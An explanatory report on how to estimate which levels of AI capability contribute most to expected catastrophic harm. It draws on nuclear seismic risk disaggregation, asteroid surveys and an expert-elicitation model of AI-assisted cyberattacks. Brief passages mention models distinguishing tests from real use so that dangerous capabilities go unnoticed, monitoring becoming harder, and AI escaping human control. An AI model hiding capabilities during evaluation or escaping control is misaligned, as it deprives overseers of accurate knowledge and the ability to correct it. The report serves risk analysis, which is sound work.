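# Which levels of AI capability contribute most to expected catastrophic harm

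## What does it mean for one capability range to dominate expected harm?

A range of AI capability dominates expected harm when systems in that range account for most of the total, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. The range might cover systems about as capable as today's, slightly stronger ones, or systems far beyond human ability. Researchers often ask how likely frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, is to cause a catastrophe, but they can also ask which of these systems would cause it.

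An overall probability of catastrophe does not show which capability range contributes most to the expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That figure would be the same whether all the danger lay in models on sale next year or in models two decades away, but the sensible responses would differ. Governments would hurry to protect hospitals and power grids from attack if the danger were near, and could put more into research on controlling systems that do not exist yet if it were distant. Setting capability levels that trigger safety requirements also takes some view of where on the scale the harm lies. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)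 that in late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, and asked that companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level.

Risk managers in other fields already reason this way. According to Saeri and colleagues' summary, the international standard ISO 31000 advises them to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Seismologists divide the hazard at a site among earthquakes of different magnitudes and distances. For AI, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends working first on the scenarios likely to add most to overall risk.

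### The basic terms

A capability level is how well a system performs the tasks that matter for a stated route to harm. The route has to be stated because a model may be expert at finding flaws in software and mediocre at planning laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls current capabilities "jagged" for this reason. Lawmakers use the amount of computing that went into training a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

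A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, since the same skills serve good and bad ends, and traces each hazard through an event to a consequence. For weapons, the hazard is a model that could help someone make a biological or chemical agent, the event is the agent's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The hazard can exist for years without the event. Touzet and colleagues therefore insist that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and never its output, because risk also depends on who the attackers are, what they target and how the harm unfolds. Companies still rely on capability because it is easier to evaluate than risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, and several have set capability thresholds, levels at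 which they commit to added safeguards.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do damage, for example to write malware. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management (2026)* adopts a slightly wider definition from Bengio and colleagues, which includes cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. The paper adds that even a permanent loss of control would not always end in extinction or catastrophe. The size of the harm therefore needs its own estimate.

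Safeguards make harm less likely or less severe. Examples are a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions, and a sandbox, which is a computing environment cut off from outside networks. Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, which exists before safeguards are applied, from residual risk, which remains afterward. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out this distinction for frontier AI.

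### How large a loss counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, but no single figure marks where it begins. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and Illinois has adopted a virtually identical one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety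 Law* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 set the limit at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Others set much higher thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* concerns "severe harm", defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That threshold may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework. Saeri and colleagues gave their expert panel examples of the threshold, including more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Chin illustrates catastrophic risk with several million deaths.

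These limits can't all be ranked by severity, because OpenAI's is lower than the expert panel's in deaths but higher in money. The panel's limit is 20,000 times California's in casualties but only 100 times in money. The choice of limit can change which capability range dominates expected harm. A single AI-run attack on a hospital network might pass California's limit, and systems not much stronger than today's could plausibly carry one out. A limit of a million deaths would exclude every such incident and probably shift a larger share of the counted expected harm to stronger systems.

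### Exposure times conditional harm

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that using some system for a year creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills a million. Each possibility adds 10 expected deaths, for a total of 20, although in almost every such year nobody dies.

To divide the total by capability level, one multiplies two quantities at each level and adds up the results:

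H = Σ E(c) × h(c), summed over all capability levels c.

Here H is total expected harm over some period, and E(c) is exposure, meaning how long and at what scale systems of level c are in use. A coding agent with ten million users has far more exposure in a year than the same agent with fifty testers. For a level that no system has reached, exposure must be multiplied by the probability of reaching it, so a 10% chance of 100 million user-years counts as 10 million.

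The other factor, h(c), is conditional harm, which is the expected harm per unit of exposure at level c with the safeguards then in place. If the coding agent's developer adds a filter that blocks most requests to attack other people's computers, the number of users may stay the same, but each year of use carries less expected harm. Regulators in other industries set limits per unit of exposure. Ziosi and colleagues note that US aviation authorities allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators state the tolerable risk of death per plant-year. An airline that doubles its flying hours at a constant failure rate doubles its expected accidents. Likewise, doubling exposure to AI at level c while h(c) stays constant doubles the expected harm from that level.

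Level c contributes E(c) × h(c) to H. The dominant range is the narrowest range of levels that accounts for a stated share of H, such as 80%. The sum can cover a single route to harm, such as cyberattack, or several routes added together. This method assumes that harm builds up with use, so danger that comes from reaching a level even briefly needs separate treatment.

### Three meanings of "the most important level"

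People who call a level of AI capability the most important may mean that it is the most dangerous per unit of exposure, that it contributes most to total expected harm, or that one more unit of prevention would avert the most harm there. A level can be the most important in one of these senses but not in the others, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

| Capability level | Expected exposure (million user-years) | Conditional harm (expected deaths per million user-years) | Contribution (expected deaths) | Share of total | Expected deaths averted by the next $10 million of prevention |
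|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 11% | 400 |
| Slightly stronger | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 67% | 300 |
| Far stronger | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 22% | 200 |

Systems far stronger than today's are the most dangerous per year of use, at 200 expected deaths per million user-years. Slightly stronger systems contribute the most expected harm, because people use them a hundred times as much as the far stronger ones. But the next $10 million prevents the most harm if spent on today's systems, assuming that a cheap known fix removes 40% of their harm, while the same money removes 5% of the harm from slightly stronger systems and 10% from far stronger ones. Which range dominates also depends on how much of the total harm it must cover. Slightly stronger systems alone account for 67%, but reaching 80% requires including the far stronger ones, since today's and slightly stronger systems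 together account for only 78%.

Each meaning suits a different decision. A regulator who could remove a million user-years at any level for the same cost should remove them where conditional harm is highest, at least if the users do not move to another dangerous system. An engineer with a safeguard that cuts harm by the same fraction everywhere should install it first at the level that contributes most. When costs and success rates differ between levels, as they usually will, only the last column shows where the money should go. The ISO advice to spend in proportion to expected harm ignores these differences, so it is at best a rule of thumb for cases where nobody knows how well prevention works.

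The expert panel of Saeri and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far a risk's size and preventability can diverge. The 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, first assuming that existing practices continue and then assuming pragmatic mitigations. In the first scenario, they gave 18 kinds at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, with dangerous capabilities highest at 21.5%. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%. The researchers stress that these figures are averages of expert opinion, and the risks are divided by kind, not by capability level. Still, ranking the risks by size in the first scenario would not have shown which 13 would fall below 10% with mitigations.

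A very dangerous capability level can contribute little to total expected harm if systems seldom reach it or developers guard it well. In the table, the far stronger systems account for 22% of expected deaths, given a 10% chance that anyone builds them. If they were certain to be built, expected deaths from them would be ten times higher, and their share would rise to 74%. If the chance stayed at 10% but safeguards prevented 95% of the harm from these systems, their share would fall to between 1% and 2%.

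OpenAI's recent models are a real example, though nobody has published the numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without human direction at every stage. The inherent risk at that level is high, but how much Astra adds to expected harm depends on whether the stronger safeguards OpenAI requires for it work. OpenAI has also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to gain more time to meet its safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

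Withholding a model from release reduces exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because staff may still train, test and use the model. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

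### Why harm need not rise steadily with capability

A more capable system would usually be more dangerous if nothing else changed, but developers add protections as capability grows. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI now assesses at each stage, from training to public release, whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Where such measures work, conditional harm may fall at the level where a capability becomes serious.

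Safeguards may also fail at higher capability levels. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability increases, according to InfoCom. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. Monitoring also costs money. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives a company under competitive pressure a reason to use less of it.

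Defences outside the laboratory also change. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful to both defenders and attackers. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain which side will benefit more. If defenders do, the conditional harm of a given capability level falls over time even though the systems at that level don't change, so an estimate of h(c) needs to specify a date.

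How a developer releases a model can affect expected harm more than a difference in capability does. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without monitoring. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A weaker open-weight model could therefore have both greater exposure and higher conditional harm than a stronger model behind a company's filters.

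Expected harm from loss of control is probably near zero at the lowest capability levels. Bengio and colleagues judged that then-current systems lacked the capabilities for it, but their evidence predates December 2025 and so excludes the models of 2026. Whether the danger keeps growing with capability is disputed. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system, one that behaves as people intend, if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, which suggests that the danger does keep growing. A rival argument is that it peaks at moderate superintelligence.

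## How do other fields find the range that dominates a risk?

Nuclear engineers have a standard way to find which strength of earthquake shaking contributes most to the risk of a power plant failing. They estimate how often each strength of shaking occurs and how likely the plant is to fail at that strength, then multiply the two. Most of the risk usually comes from shaking of intermediate strength, because weak shaking seldom damages a plant and the strongest shaking hardly ever happens. In the AI calculation, exposure takes the place of the frequency and conditional harm takes the place of the chance of failure.

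### Hazard and fragility curves

A hazard curve gives the average number of times a year that shaking at a site exceeds each strength. Engineers measure strength as an acceleration in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity. *Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment for the Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2018), by PG&E, the Californian utility that runs the plant, estimates that shaking there exceeds 1.85 g about once in 10,000 years and 3.53 g about once in 100,000 years. Shaking between those strengths therefore occurs about nine times in 100,000 years. These figures are for the acceleration of a structure that sways five times a second, which at this site is roughly twice the peak acceleration of the ground.

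Seismologists can divide earthquake hazard by source. Four faults close to the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant account for more than 90% of its hazard from shaking above about 0.3 g. To learn which strength of shaking most endangers the plant, engineers also need to know how the plant responds to shaking.

A fragility curve gives the probability that a structure or piece of equipment fails at each strength of shaking. Engineers usually assume an S-shaped curve defined by a median capacity (the strength of shaking at which failure has a 50% chance) and a spread. *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragilty Analysis* (Salmon and Whittaker, 2015) plots the curve for a component with a median capacity of 0.47 g. With the paper's assumed spread, the component's chance of failure is about 1% at half that acceleration and about 99% at twice it.

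A nuclear power plant has thousands of parts, so analysts trace which combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. *Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Nuclear Power Plants Using Response-Based Fragility Curves* (Shen, Chang and Huang, 2013) examines one such combination for a sample plant. An earthquake cuts off outside power and disables the water system that the emergency diesel generators depend on. The reactor shuts down correctly and a backup system cools it for about eight hours, but then the last water supply fails. The researchers simulated the plant's buildings under 20 earthquake records at each of eight strengths. From those runs they generated 50,000 statistically similar cases per strength and counted how many ended in core damage.

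Salmon and Whittaker give the formula that combines the two curves:

P_F = −∫ (dH/da) P(F|a) da, taken over all strengths a from zero upward.

P_F is the average number of failures per year, and a is the strength of shaking. H(a) is the hazard curve (H does not mean total expected harm here). Its slope, dH/da, is negative because stronger shaking is rarer, so the minus sign makes the result positive. The product −(dH/da) da is the yearly frequency of shaking within a narrow band of strengths. P(F|a) is the fragility curve, the probability of failure F given shaking of strength a. The integral multiplies each band's frequency by its probability of failure and adds up the results.

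Analysts usually divide the scale into bands and add up the bands' products. Each band's share of the total is its contribution to the risk, and calculating these shares is called disaggregation.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. After calculating the risk to a plant, its owner strengthens the plant and calculates again.

| Shaking | Occurrences per million years | Chance of failure | Failures per million years | Share | Chance of failure after strengthening | Failures per million years after strengthening | Share after strengthening |
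|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Moderate | 100 | 1% | 1 | 15% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Strong | 15 | 20% | 3 | 45% | 3% | 0.45 | 24% |
| Severe | 3 | 70% | 2.1 | 31% | 30% | 0.9 | 48% |
| Extreme | 0.5 | 95% | 0.475 | 7% | 80% | 0.4 | 22% |
| Total | | | 6.7 | | | 1.9 | |

Strong shaking contributes most at first, although weak shaking is 67 times as common and extreme shaking is almost five times as likely to cause a failure. From weak to moderate shaking, the contribution grows because the chance of failure rises a hundredfold while the frequency falls only tenfold. From strong to severe shaking, the contribution shrinks because the chance of failure rises 3.5 times while the frequency falls fivefold. The contribution peaks where the chance of failure stops rising faster than the frequency falls, which has to happen somewhere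 because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Strengthening the plant prevents 72% of failures, and severe shaking becomes the range that causes the most failures. Extreme shaking's share of failures triples, from 7% to 22%, even though it causes slightly fewer failures than before. Its share can grow simply because the strengthening works better against weaker shaking. In the same way, the most capable AI models would account for a larger share of harm if safeguards removed most of the harm from ordinary models but little of the harm from the most capable ones.

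### Results from nuclear plants

PG&E divided Diablo Canyon's earthquake risk into 16 bands. The table merges some of them.

| Shaking (g) | Occurs about once in | Chance of core damage | Share of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.35 | 60 years | 0.004% | 2.4% |
| 0.35–1.75 | 310 years | 0.02% | 1.9% |
| 1.75–2 | 28,000 years | 3% | 3.8% |
| 2–2.5 | 29,000 years | 12% | 15.5% |
| 2.5–3 | 63,000 years | 37% | 21.2% |
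| 3–3.5 | 150,000 years | 99% | 23.8% |
| 3.5–4 | 250,000 years | 97% | 14.0% |
| 4–6 | 230,000 years | 97% | 15.3% |
| 6–9 | 1.6 million years | 97% | 2.2% |

PG&E expected core damage about once in 36,000 years, and shaking of 2 to 6 g accounts for about 90% of that risk. The largest share comes from shaking of 3 to 3.5 g, where damage becomes almost certain. Above 6 g the plant would almost surely be lost, but such shaking is so rare that it adds only about 2%. These figures date from 2018, and PG&E has since raised its estimate of how fast the plant's main fault slips (Seitz, Johnson and colleagues, 2024, *Initial Review of the PG&E "Updated Seismic Assessment, February 2024"*).

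The weakest shaking contributes more than all shaking from 0.35 to 1.75 g combined. It is very common, and a few of the accidents that can follow it don't require any damage to buildings. In one, the reactor does not shut down automatically and the operators fail to shut it down by hand. Widely used AI systems of modest ability could likewise add noticeable harm because they are used so much, even if stronger systems account for most of the total.

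Stronger shaking matters more for worse outcomes. PG&E also estimated the frequency of accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early. The six most frequent paths to such a release all involve shaking above 3 g. The most frequent, a failure of the containment building's outer shell at 4 to 6 g, accounts for about a fifth of the total frequency of these releases. By contrast, many of the leading paths to core damage involve only 2 to 2.5 g. This fits the expectation that a higher threshold for catastrophe would move the dominant range of AI capability upward.

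Shen and colleagues got a lower range for their sample plant, assumed to be near Taipei. They measured shaking in essentially the same way as PG&E but included only two accident paths. Shaking of 1.2 to 2.4 g produced 63% of the core damage, with a peak at 1.6 to 2 g. The dominant range thus depends on the plant and the site. An AI estimate would also depend on how well hospitals, power grids and laboratories are defended, so the same models could have different dominant ranges in two countries.

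The analysis stopped at 3.2 g. Stronger shaking should occur less than once in a million years near Taipei, so even if it always destroyed the core, it would add only about 12% to the total. Engineers can therefore use the hazard curve to put an upper limit on the risk they left out. AI researchers who leave out very capable systems have no comparable curve for estimating how much risk they may be missing.

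### How the choice of bands affects the answer

The number of bands also affects the estimate. *Analysis of setting the ground motion level in seismic probabilistic safety assessment* (Kim and Kim, 2019) calculates the risk to a simplified plant using one, two, five and nine bands. The one-band calculation treats all shaking from 0.1 to 1 g as 0.55 g, although 78% of it is below 0.2 g. With more bands, the total comes closer to the exact integral. A single band also cannot show which levels of shaking contribute most to the risk.

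Analysts must also choose one strength of shaking to represent each band. *Impact of representative ground motion level on seismic PSA* (Kim and Kim, 2025) proves that using the weakest shaking in each band underestimates the risk and using the strongest overestimates it. Using the midpoint can do either. The number of bands is also left to the analysts' judgement, and the paper lists assessments of three American plants that used 8, 9 and 16.

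The same problem arises in AI when researchers use broad categories such as "slightly stronger than today". If harm rises with capability within a category, tests on its weakest model would understate the harm from the whole category. A category can also appear to dominate only because it is wide. In the Diablo Canyon table, the 4 to 6 g range has a larger share than the 3.5 to 4 g range, but it is four times as wide.

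Risk is also harder to estimate when a component can fail in several ways at similar strengths of shaking. Engineers often count only the component's weakest point. Salmon and Whittaker tested this shortcut on a component that can fail in two ways, with median capacities of 2.85 and 3 g. When the two failures were only weakly correlated, the true frequency of failure was 31% higher than the shortcut's estimate. Adding the two frequencies would have overestimated the true frequency by 43%, because some earthquakes cause both failures. The shortcut's error was much smaller when the failures were strongly correlated.

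A similar choice arises when a single level of AI capability creates several routes to harm. Counting only the most dangerous route misses harm from the rest, but adding up the harm from every route can count some deaths twice, for instance when the same attack appears in one estimate as misuse and in another as an AI system escaping control.

### Asteroids and the effect of searching

Losses from asteroid impacts vary enormously. A small asteroid may flatten a city, while a large one could disrupt the whole planet's climate. The risk from each size is therefore the frequency of impact multiplied by the casualties it would cause. Unlike the damage from an earthquake at a plant, which stops growing once the plant is certain to fail, the damage from an asteroid keeps growing with its size.

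*Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017), written for NASA, estimates that objects wider than 1 kilometre hit Earth about once every 500,000 years. It estimates that objects about 50 metres wide, roughly the smallest size at which most asteroids get through the atmosphere, hit about once every thousand years.

Once astronomers know from an asteroid's orbit that it will miss Earth, they can leave it out of their estimate of expected casualties. The remaining risk comes mainly from objects they have not found. NASA first aimed to find 90% of the objects wider than 1 kilometre by the end of 2008. As the surveys progressed, it asked a scientific team whether to extend the search to smaller and much more numerous objects, and the team reported in 2003.

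Stokes and colleagues found that large asteroids still accounted for most of the remaining impact risk, even after a search that had concentrated on them. Assuming that the surveys then running continued, they estimated that undiscovered objects would cause an average of about 180 casualties a year in 2023. About 95% of that risk came from global climate disruption after large impacts, and only about 5% from regional damage by smaller objects hitting land. Few large asteroids remained undiscovered, but they dominated the risk because a single impact could cause so many casualties.

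The team nevertheless recommended a search for 90% of objects wider than 140 metres. Telescopes that can find objects of that size will also find most of the larger ones that earlier surveys missed. The team calculated that the resulting catalogue would cover 99% of the risk to people from an impact without warning. It put the remaining risk at fewer than 80 casualties a year, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If the search removed nearly all the global risk, as the team also concluded, the 5% of risk that comes from regional damage would leave fewer than ten casualties a year.

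So the best size to design a search around was smaller than the size that carried most of the risk. The team also considered cost, and advised against a special search for comets because they made up only about 1% of the risk and are difficult to catalogue. For AI, a safeguard strong enough for a very capable model would probably also work on weaker ones, so it could be useful well below the capability level it was designed for. A safeguard designed for weaker models is less likely to work on stronger ones, because monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

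### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Multiplying exposure by conditional harm is as valid for AI as it is for earthquakes, because that is how expected loss is calculated. But the engineering method also assumes that the two curves are independent. Strengthening a plant does not affect the faults beneath it, and one earthquake does not make later ones better at exploiting the plant's weaknesses. AI breaks this independence in several ways.

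#### Levels arrive in sequence

Geologists can estimate from a fault's slip rate how often it will produce large earthquakes, and that rate changes little over a plant's lifetime. A 3 g shock can occur without a 2 g shock coming first, whereas AI capability generally rises through lower levels to higher ones, and does so only once. Researchers have no long record of how often each level occurs, so they have to forecast when developers will reach it and how many months people will use it before stronger systems take over. Older systems may also stay in use, so exposure at a low level can keep growing after developers release more capable ones.

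#### Attackers and defenders respond

In the invented example, strengthening the plant prevented 72% of failures because the earthquakes stayed the same. If a hospital network strengthened its defenses by as much, some criminals would switch to a water company or wait for a more capable model. Society would avoid less than 72% of the harm, and some of the remaining harm would move to a higher capability level. Defenders also adapt, which can lower the conditional harm of a given capability level from one year to the next.

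This makes a fixed fragility curve a poor description of AI risk. Analysts could draw a new curve for each year and each set of safeguards, but they would also have to estimate how attackers would react to those safeguards. Leaving out that reaction would make prevention look more effective than it is.

#### An early catastrophe changes what follows

Adding up the bands works for reactors because accidents are rare. At Diablo Canyon, the chance that core damage in one year prevents a later accident is too small to matter. For AI, some people think catastrophe is likely enough that the order of events changes the answer.

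Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI passes through three levels, and that the chance of catastrophe at each, if development gets that far, is 30%, 40% and 50%. Suppose also that any catastrophe would be equally bad and would end AI development. AI is certain to reach the lowest level, which therefore contributes a 30% chance of catastrophe. It has a 70% chance of reaching the middle level, which contributes 28%. It has a 42% chance of getting past both, so the highest level contributes only 21%. The most dangerous level contributes least because a catastrophe at a lower level often ends development first. Adding 30%, 40% and 50% would give an impossible total of 120%.

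If all three chances were a hundred times smaller, the order would hardly matter and the highest level would contribute most. Adding the chances is therefore a reasonable shortcut for someone who thinks the risk is below a few per cent, but a bad one for someone who thinks it is 50%.

AI development might also continue under different conditions after a catastrophe. Governments could impose stricter safeguards, reducing the harm from later systems, or the damage could weaken the institutions meant to enforce safeguards. Even smaller incidents can change these conditions. OpenAI, for example, tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident.

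#### The measure and the evidence are weaker

Acceleration has a physical unit, but engineers sometimes need more than one measure of shaking. In Salmon and Whittaker's example, shaking at about two cycles a second makes a water tank's anchorage fail, while slower shaking makes the water slosh over the wall. A single acceleration figure would not rank earthquakes correctly for both failures. The problem is likely to be worse for AI systems, because they have many abilities that can vary separately.

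Engineers can also check a fragility curve against structural calculations and the condition of equipment after past earthquakes. Nobody has a record of catastrophes at different levels of AI capability, and the most capable systems in the calculation do not yet exist. Researchers must therefore estimate conditional harm from less direct evidence, such as tests of models, smaller incidents and expert judgement.

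## How is harm estimated at a given level of AI capability?

Researchers can estimate the harm that AI of a given ability would cause by splitting an attack into parts, asking experts how far the AI would improve each part, and multiplying the answers. In December 2025, the research group SaferAI published a six-step method of this kind in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The steps are to choose attack scenarios, split each into factors, estimate the factors without AI, choose test scores that indicate what an AI system can do, ask experts how the factors would change at each score, and combine the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI also intends the method for biological weapons,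 manipulation and loss of control, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

### Four factors multiplied together

When people misuse AI, the expected harm per year is a product of four factors:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts because AI may both draw in people who previously lacked the skill and let existing gangs work faster. The numbers below are invented.

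| Factor | Without AI | With a moderately capable system | With a highly capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 240 | 400 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $57.6 million | $270 million |

No factor more than triples between the first column and the last, but expected harm rises 13.5 times because the increases multiply.

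The probability of success is itself a product, since an attacker usually has to complete several steps. Suppose there are three steps, and the chances of completing them without AI are 50%, 40% and 25%. Multiplying these gives the 5% in the table. An AI system that raises only the last chance, from 25% to 40%, raises the probability of success to 8%. A step that few attackers can complete is a bottleneck, and harm can jump at the capability level where AI removes that bottleneck.

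Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues' example categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to estimate, so the researchers keep a few that are realistic, that resemble past attacks and that AI seems likely to change. This favours familiar crimes over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. The researchers think new kinds of attack make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be right, but leaving out such attacks is a serious gap for anyone interested in much more capable systems.

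The estimate without AI, called the baseline, comes from past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist then reviews it. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though only one person was tested. The baseline matters because criminals would do some of the damage anyway. In the table, the moderately capable system adds $37.6 million a year and the highly capable one adds $250 million. Loss of control has no such baseline.

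### From benchmark scores to real attacks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers can give to many AI systems. Controlled experiments, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it, measure uplift more directly. But they are expensive, and each result applies only to the system tested, which a better one may soon replace. SaferAI therefore used benchmarks as its indicators, looking for realistic tasks that other researchers trust and that current systems mostly fail.

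The cyber study used tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 problems from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ordered the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, merged the rankings and asked a specialist to check part of the result. They picked five tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard.

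For each of the five tasks, an expert imagines an AI system that can solve that task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time, but usually fails at harder ones. The expert then estimates what an attacker with full access to that system would achieve. One question might be how likely a criminal group is to succeed in writing a certain type of malware, and another how many groups would attempt the attack. Murray and colleagues encourage experts to consider what else such a system could probably do, because a contest problem matters only as a sign of broader ability.

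The experts answer in two rounds, using a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). In the first round, each works alone and gives four numbers per question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons in a workshop, where skilled forecasters question them. Afterwards, each expert makes a final set of estimates, without having to agree with the group.

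Murray and four co-authors had already tried this on a small scale in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They used IDEA to link performance on Cybench to one factor in a model of a cyberattack. The later study had to link benchmarks to every factor that AI might change. One ransomware scenario had ten factors, so each expert faced 50 questions per round. Murray and colleagues estimate that a single scenario takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the area of risk. To save effort, they do not ask about steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time, because AI can raise that rate only a little.

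### Combining the answers

Multiplying the experts' best guesses would give the wrong average. A best guess is usually the value that someone thinks most likely, and rare large losses can pull the average well above it. The researchers therefore turn each set of answers into a probability distribution. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, they calculate the mean as

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6,

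where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If the damage from an attack is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $21 million, the mean is $5 million.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the expected loss, not how much actual losses would vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates total risk when rare, extreme losses account for much of it.

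### The nine cyber scenarios

The cyber study grades attackers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. Level 3 is comparable to ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million, and level 5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The last column of the table gives Murray and colleagues' estimates of how the best AI of October 2025 changes expected harm, compared with no useful AI.

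| Attacker level | Attack | Expected harm with the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing to redirect a firm's invoice payments | Higher, with the largest relative increase |
| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords by phishing, to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding an online service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small or medium firm | Higher |
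| 3 | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a very large electricity company | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

The researchers compared three capability levels. At the baseline, AI cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task. At the state of the art, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. At saturation, AI can solve even the hardest tasks on both benchmarks. The researchers assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond with new protections.

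In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was above the baseline with state-of-the-art AI, and higher still with AI that had saturated the benchmarks. The estimates for the scenario about the very large electricity company assumed that AI in 2025 could not yet help meaningfully with sophisticated break-ins, but that AI that had saturated the benchmarks probably could. A bottleneck like this delays the increase in harm until AI is more capable.

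The two decreases probably result at least partly from the method. A language model supplied the estimates for both scenarios. Its estimates reflected the plausible view that AI tools of 2025 would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which alone can lower a mean. For example, suppose the estimate with AI for the attack whose damage is most likely $2 million and averages $5 million is most likely $2.2 million, with a range of only $1.5 million to $3 million. The mean then falls to $2.2 million, so expected harm drops by more than half even though the most likely damage rises by a tenth.

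#### Which attackers gain most

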